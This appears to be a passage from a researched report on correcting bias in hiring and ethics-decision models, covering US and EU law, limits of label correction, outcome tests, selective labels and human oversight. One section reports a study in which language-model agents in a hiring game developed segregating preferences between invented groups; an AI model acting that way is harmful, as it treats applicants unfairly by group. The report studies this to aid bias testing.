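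Employers who want to deliberately favour a disadvantaged group also have less legal protection now. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in June 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary affirmative action plans remain in force. But those decisions predate the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores, so they are a weak defence for setting different cut-offs by group.

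Private lawsuits don't depend on the EEOC. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its screening tools. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, including the one about race, to continue. She accepted that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

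### European rules on racial data

EU data protection law forbids processing data about racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Without such data, developers cannot calculate selection rates by race or set a different cut-off for each group.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software. They may use racial data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the racial data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Act's main duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and extending the exception to other systems.

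The exception suits a developer who uses racial data to test or retrain a model and then deletes the data. It fits group cut-offs poorly, because the system would need data on the race of every new applicant for as long as it was in use. The exception also covers only the handling of data, so a lower cut-off for one racial group would still have to comply with the EU's separate ban on racial discrimination. That ban allows some measures to compensate for disadvantage but doesn't give developers a general right to set cut-offs by race.

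## What no adjustment of a trained model can settle

Reweighting, activation edits and group cut-offs can all make a model's verdicts meet a target. Somebody still has to choose the target, and the panel's 1,000 verdicts don't contain enough information to settle that choice.

### Three explanations for the same gap

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, treat correction as an attempt to work back from biased data to a fair world that nobody can observe. When biased judges have changed some of the labels, the equation connecting the two worlds within each racial group comes to:

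share shortlisted = *d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*w*

Here *d* is the share of the group that deserves a place, *m* is the share of deserving people the judges miss, and *w* is the share of undeserving people they let through. The records supply only the left side, which is 50% for the panel's white applicants and 30% for its Black applicants. Many values of the other three numbers fit, including these:

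| | Panel underrates Black applicants | Panel overrates white applicants | Qualifications differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving, white and Black | 50% and 50% | 30% and 30% | 50% and 30% |
| Panel's mistakes | Rejects 40 deserving Black applicants | Accepts 160 undeserving white applicants | None |
| Gap in a paired test on the panel | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Gap when race is hidden | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
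| Shortlisted applicants who later succeed, white and Black | 100% and 100% | 60% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

The right correction could therefore be to shortlist more Black applicants, fewer white ones, or the same people as before.

More detailed files help a little by ruling out some explanations. If the panel missed 40% of deserving Black applicants at random and never accepted an undeserving one, it couldn't shortlist more than 60% of Black applicants with any one kind of file. A developer who found that the panel shortlisted 90% of Black applicants with one kind of file could reject that explanation. Favier and colleagues derive conditions for checking such assumptions against the data, but data can meet the conditions even when the assumption is wrong. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) likewise says that, without a measurable truth to compare against, methods for correcting labels in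 working products depend on assumptions about each group that may not hold.

Settling the matter requires evidence from outside the verdicts. A paired test on the panel, or a second reading with race hidden, can show whether race affects its decisions, but not whether the panel is too hard on Black applicants or too easy on white ones. Later performance can show that, because some white applicants will fail if the panel overrated them. But performance figures look the same whether the panel rejects deserving Black applicants or the groups' qualifications really differ, so an organisation needs both kinds of evidence. The tests also require the original judges, who may have left if the verdicts are ten years old.

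Hiding race is difficult. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had reviewers judge 1,200 applications for research funding from the US National Institutes of Health, both in the standard format and with identifying details removed. Black scientists had written 400 of the applications and white scientists 800, and the researchers had matched half of the white scientists' applications to the Black scientists'. Removing the details made it harder, but not impossible, for reviewers to guess who the applicants were. Taffe (2021) writes in a commentary, *Blinding peer review*, that concealment only partly closes the gap between white and Black applicants.

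The remaining gap could come from reviewers who guessed correctly or from differences between the applications. The part that closed isn't clearly an effect of race either, because removing a scientist's name also hides their reputation.

### What selection does to the evidence

Later performance seems the more objective check. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares racial groups by how often accepted applicants succeed rather than how often judges accept them. If accepted Black applicants do better than accepted white ones, the judges presumably held Black applicants to a higher standard.

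The outcome test can give a wrong result even with perfect records. Suppose a panel accepts every applicant, Black or white, who has at least a 50% chance of success. Half of the white applicants it accepts have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance, so 75% of them succeed. Among the Black applicants it accepts, a quarter have a 90% chance and the rest have a 60% chance, so 67.5% succeed. The test would wrongly suggest that the panel had held Black applicants to a lower standard.

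Statisticians call this infra-marginality, because the averages include people well above the bar and so are weak evidence of where the bar is. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel developed an alternative test that estimates the bar and the spread of risk in each group together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simple outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory.

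Rejected applicants are a bigger problem because their outcomes are missing. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that it also affects courts, since a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial.

One standard correction gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) notes that this can make the results very unstable when the chance of acceptance is small. If the panel never accepts anyone with a certain kind of file, there is nobody to give the extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the judges knew.

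An organisation could get the missing evidence by accepting some rejected applicants at random. If the 140 applicants the panel rejected included 40 deserving Black applicants, and the organisation accepted ten of the 140 by lottery, there would be only about a 3% chance that none of the ten succeeded. Performance is noisier than this in practice, so a real test would need more people. But few employers will hire people they have just turned down, and the method is out of the question for kidney transplants.

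Disagreement between judges is an easier source of outcome data. A lenient judge accepts some people whom a strict judge would reject, so the lenient judge's cases reveal outcomes that would otherwise be missing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when this is enough to measure a model's errors exactly, and describes the necessary assumptions as "overly strong". Disagreement also can't reveal outcomes for applicants whom every judge rejects, the group in which a shared prejudice would do the most harm.

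Even complete outcome data can leave out something the judges were right to care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this "omitted payoffs bias". For example, a medical school might reasonably value an applicant's willingness to work in a poor district, which exam results don't record. If the admissions panel's verdicts differ from those of a model that predicts exam results, the panel isn't necessarily wrong.

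### Can a model outdo the committees it learned from?

A model of a hospital ethics committee can learn only from the committee's verdicts. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model, METHAD, built to advise on whether a medical treatment should go ahead. It takes 20 inputs, including the patient's life expectancy, quality of life and capacity to make decisions. It weighs them under the principles of doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, and returns a number from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

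The researchers collected 69 cases from ethics casebooks. Where a casebook suggested no answer, their institute's ethics team supplied the verdict committees would most likely reach. METHAD matched the labels in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the held-out test cases.

At first the model was much too willing to override competent patients who refused a beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. The team reduced the problem by adding variations of cases in which the patient's autonomy is decisive. They could do this because most ethicists already agree about such refusals.

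Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (*How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, 2022) argue that a model like METHAD can at best match ethics committees. They contrast it with models that detect lung cancer better than radiologists do. The training data for those models includes early scans in which radiologists missed cancers that were later confirmed, so the models can learn signs that the radiologists overlooked. METHAD's labels contain no such later confirmation. The paper accepts that METHAD could still help when there is no time to consult a committee, but doubts that anyone would be justified in relying on it to get the answer right.

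Meier and colleagues didn't promise more than this, since their stated aim was to replicate committees' recommendations as closely as possible. The argument implies that a model of racially biased committees will be no fairer than the committees themselves. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues consider several replies.

**Pooling many committees.** A model trained on the judgements of many committees could average out the failings of each, because a model can sometimes outperform the people it learned from. Experiments with chess support this. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models on games by players below a certain level, and some of the models played better than any of those players. A model that always picks its most probable move in effect takes a majority vote among the players, which filters out their individual blunders.

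But the method works only if the teachers make different mistakes. The chess models stopped outperforming their teachers when the training games were less diverse, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the condition as uncorrelated errors. Suppose 11 panels judge the same applicants and the majority decides:

| Each panel rejects | Majority rejects |
|---|---|
| 40% of deserving Black applicants, at random | 25% |
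| The same 40% of deserving Black applicants | 40% |
| 60% of deserving Black applicants, at random | 75% |

If the panels accept every deserving white applicant, the majority will too, so pooling leaves a racial gap in every row. In the last row it widens the gap, because the bias is strong enough to decide the majority vote. Pooling works well against careless errors, but racial bias tends to push different judges in the same direction. Kline and colleagues found that large American employers varied a lot in how they treated Black applicants, but on average still disfavored them.

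**Learning from simple cases.** Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest training a model on a very large number of ordinary people's judgements of short, simple cases, then applying it to long, difficult ones. People struggle to keep every detail of a complicated case in mind, and their intuitions shift with whichever detail they are thinking about. A model could consistently apply the weight people give each factor in simple cases. If race influences people's judgements when they read a full file but not when they read a two-line description, this method would remove that influence.

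Demaree-Cotton and colleagues themselves raise this difficulty with METHAD. Signs of cancer probably look similar in new patients, but a trade-off that is right in an easy case may be wrong in a hard one. Their example of a hard case is deciding whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. They expect a large and varied set of simple cases to solve the problem, but they do not report testing this.

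Simple cases also state as fact what staff in a real hospital have to judge. METHAD lets staff rate a patient as fully, moderately, marginally or not capable of deciding, and gives more weight to the wishes of patients rated more capable. If staff underrated Black patients' capacity, the model would discount those patients' refusals even if its weights treated everybody alike, and changing the weights would not correct the ratings. Meier and colleagues warn that the people entering the data need to avoid bias, and note that outsiders often underestimate disabled patients' quality of life.

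In **collective reflective equilibrium**, researchers would check the values that a model has learned from many people against principles and theories. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues add that researchers may first need to check that the intuitions are robust, for example that they don't change with the wording of the question.

This could make a model's judgements better than the committees', because it adds something their verdicts lack. But as in the kidney-allocation method, the improvement comes from the principle, so it covers only conflicts that people have noticed and agreed how to resolve.

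### Bias that a corrected model can learn at work

Developers usually correct a model and then test it on one case at a time. A model that works as an agent may instead make a series of decisions and remember how each one turned out, so it could form new preferences.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents come from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it is shown a job and one applicant from each group, picks one, and is told whether the choice succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model isn't told this.

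The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured how far each group ended up in its own type of job:

segregation = 2 + average over groups of ∑ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to a given type of job. The result is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the four types, 1 if each group is split evenly between two, and 2 if each is confined to one.

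| Who chose | Segregation |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Suppose nine in ten doctors succeed, whether Tufa or Weki, and the first doctor the model chooses is a Tufa who succeeds. If the model is designed to choose doctors likely to succeed, it then has no reason to try a Weki doctor, so it never collects the data that would show Weki doctors do equally well. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the model's own choices now determine which outcomes are missing.

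In most cases the pattern differed from run to run, which suggests that the models learned it during the game. Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers varied much less than the other models', so some of its segregation may reflect an existing preference for certain names or for their order in the list.

The game also doesn't penalize segregation, because a model that sticks with the same group still succeeds 90% of the time. When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, the models tried more alternatives and segregation fell, though usually not to the level of random choice. Giving the models useful facts about each person, such as age and education, also helped in a similar task about resettling refugees.

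Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, the opposite of the usual trend on tests where models answer one question at a time. All of these models are now outdated, and the study can't show whether the trend has continued.

Telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, worth 1 for the first person hired from a group for a type of job, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. With it, almost every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random choice would. But the bonus makes group membership count, so an expert who thinks race should never count would reject it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can also reduce overall success if the groups do differ in ways that matter for the job.

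The hiring game used invented groups so that existing stereotypes couldn't explain the results. It therefore doesn't show how a model would treat Black and white applicants, and training that makes models careful about race might restrain a model in that case. Still, a model that passes a paired test before its first decision may be biased by its fortieth. Developers would need to repeat the test with the model's accumulated memory included.

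### What people do with corrected advice

In most organisations, a person still makes the final decision. If the panel followed a corrected model in a random half of cases and its own judgement in the rest, it would shortlist 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, so half the gap would remain. If it overruled the model only when the model approved a Black applicant whom the panel would have rejected, the whole gap would return.

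*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a study of this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

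A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that didn't use gender or nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

| Advice | Preference by gender | Preference by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Women | Germans |
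| Fair model | None | Germans |
| Discriminatory model | Men | Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with none. The fair model neither strengthened nor weakened people's own biases. These figures support a more limited claim than the study's conclusion that people overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they preferred. The study concerned gender and nationality, so its numbers may not carry over to race.

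Other experiments have found that people follow recommendations much more often. *BiasLab* (2026) describes one in which people who received racially biased recommendations chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without recommendations chose equally across groups. If people follow corrected advice as readily, the correction will affect most decisions.

Evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic advice, cites a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race predicted when judges departed from the advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. It also cites a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of racially unequal effects, but also few good studies. An organisation that wants to know whether its correction worked therefore has to compare final decisions by race and record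 the cases in which people overrule the model.
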